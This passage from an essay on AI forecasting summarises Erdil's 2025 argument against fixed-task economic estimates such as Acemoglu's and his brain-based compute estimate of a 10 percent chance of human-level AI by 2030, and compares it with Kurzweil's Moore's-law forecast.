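An established trend is of little help in forecasting progress on tasks that AI cannot yet do. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), a former Epoch AI researcher, accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. He would start from difficulty and resource requirements for the other tasks, which he expects to bring most of the future economic gains.

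One of his examples is a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng with a table of what AI could do. It did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. Another is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent in ten years. Erdil roughly reconstructs it as follows:

1. Language models could affect 20 percent of tasks, and automation would pay for 23 percent of those, which makes 4.6 percent of all tasks.
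2. The cost of these tasks falls by 15 percent, so the same money buys 17.6 percent more of them (1/0.85 = 1.176).
3. Output therefore rises by 0.046 × 0.176, or about 0.8 percent.

The calculation is reasonable for better versions of existing language models. But it uses a fixed basket of tasks, so any task that AI learns to do later has a weight of zero.

Erdil starts instead from the human brain, which proves that some physical system can do all the mental tasks that people do. He argues that the following would be sufficient to match it:

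- about 10^15 operations per second while the system runs;
- about 10^24 operations of training, which is what the brain performs in its first 30 years, or a billion seconds;
- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime;
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which must be much smaller than 100 megabytes, because the genome has to contain it.

AI developers already have the first three for most tasks, so the uncertainty is about the algorithm. Evolution must have found it with far fewer than 10^45 operations, a limit set by thermodynamics. People have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations on AI. Erdil assumes that the number needed is equally likely to fall in any power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, and expects the total used to grow 1,000-fold by the end of the decade. That growth would cover three of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20 percent chance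 of finding the algorithm. He halves this because the model may be wrong, to get a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true probability is significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The estimate depends heavily on the upper limit. If the search needed at most 10^35 operations, the same steps would give 60 percent before halving. Thermodynamics limits how much computation evolution could have used, but that limit is little help in estimating how much engineers need. The 10 percent figure is therefore better treated as a reason not to rule out human-level AI by 2030 than as a measurement.

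The method is more useful for predicting which tasks AI will master first. Erdil expects AI to match people earliest on tasks where it has plenty of data and evolution has not given people an especially efficient algorithm. He therefore expects scientific reasoning to be easier for AI than movement and perception, which evolution has had far longer to improve. People can check that prediction without agreeing on a unit or weights.

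Forecasters can also use a trend like Moore's law to predict when computers will have enough power for a task, provided they can estimate how much the task requires. In 1999, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second. He then used Moore's law to forecast computing power and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Forecasters can do this even for functions that share no unit, but the requirements can be hard to estimate. For example, Erdil's estimate of the computation still needed to find the brain's learning algorithm spans at least 15 powers of ten.
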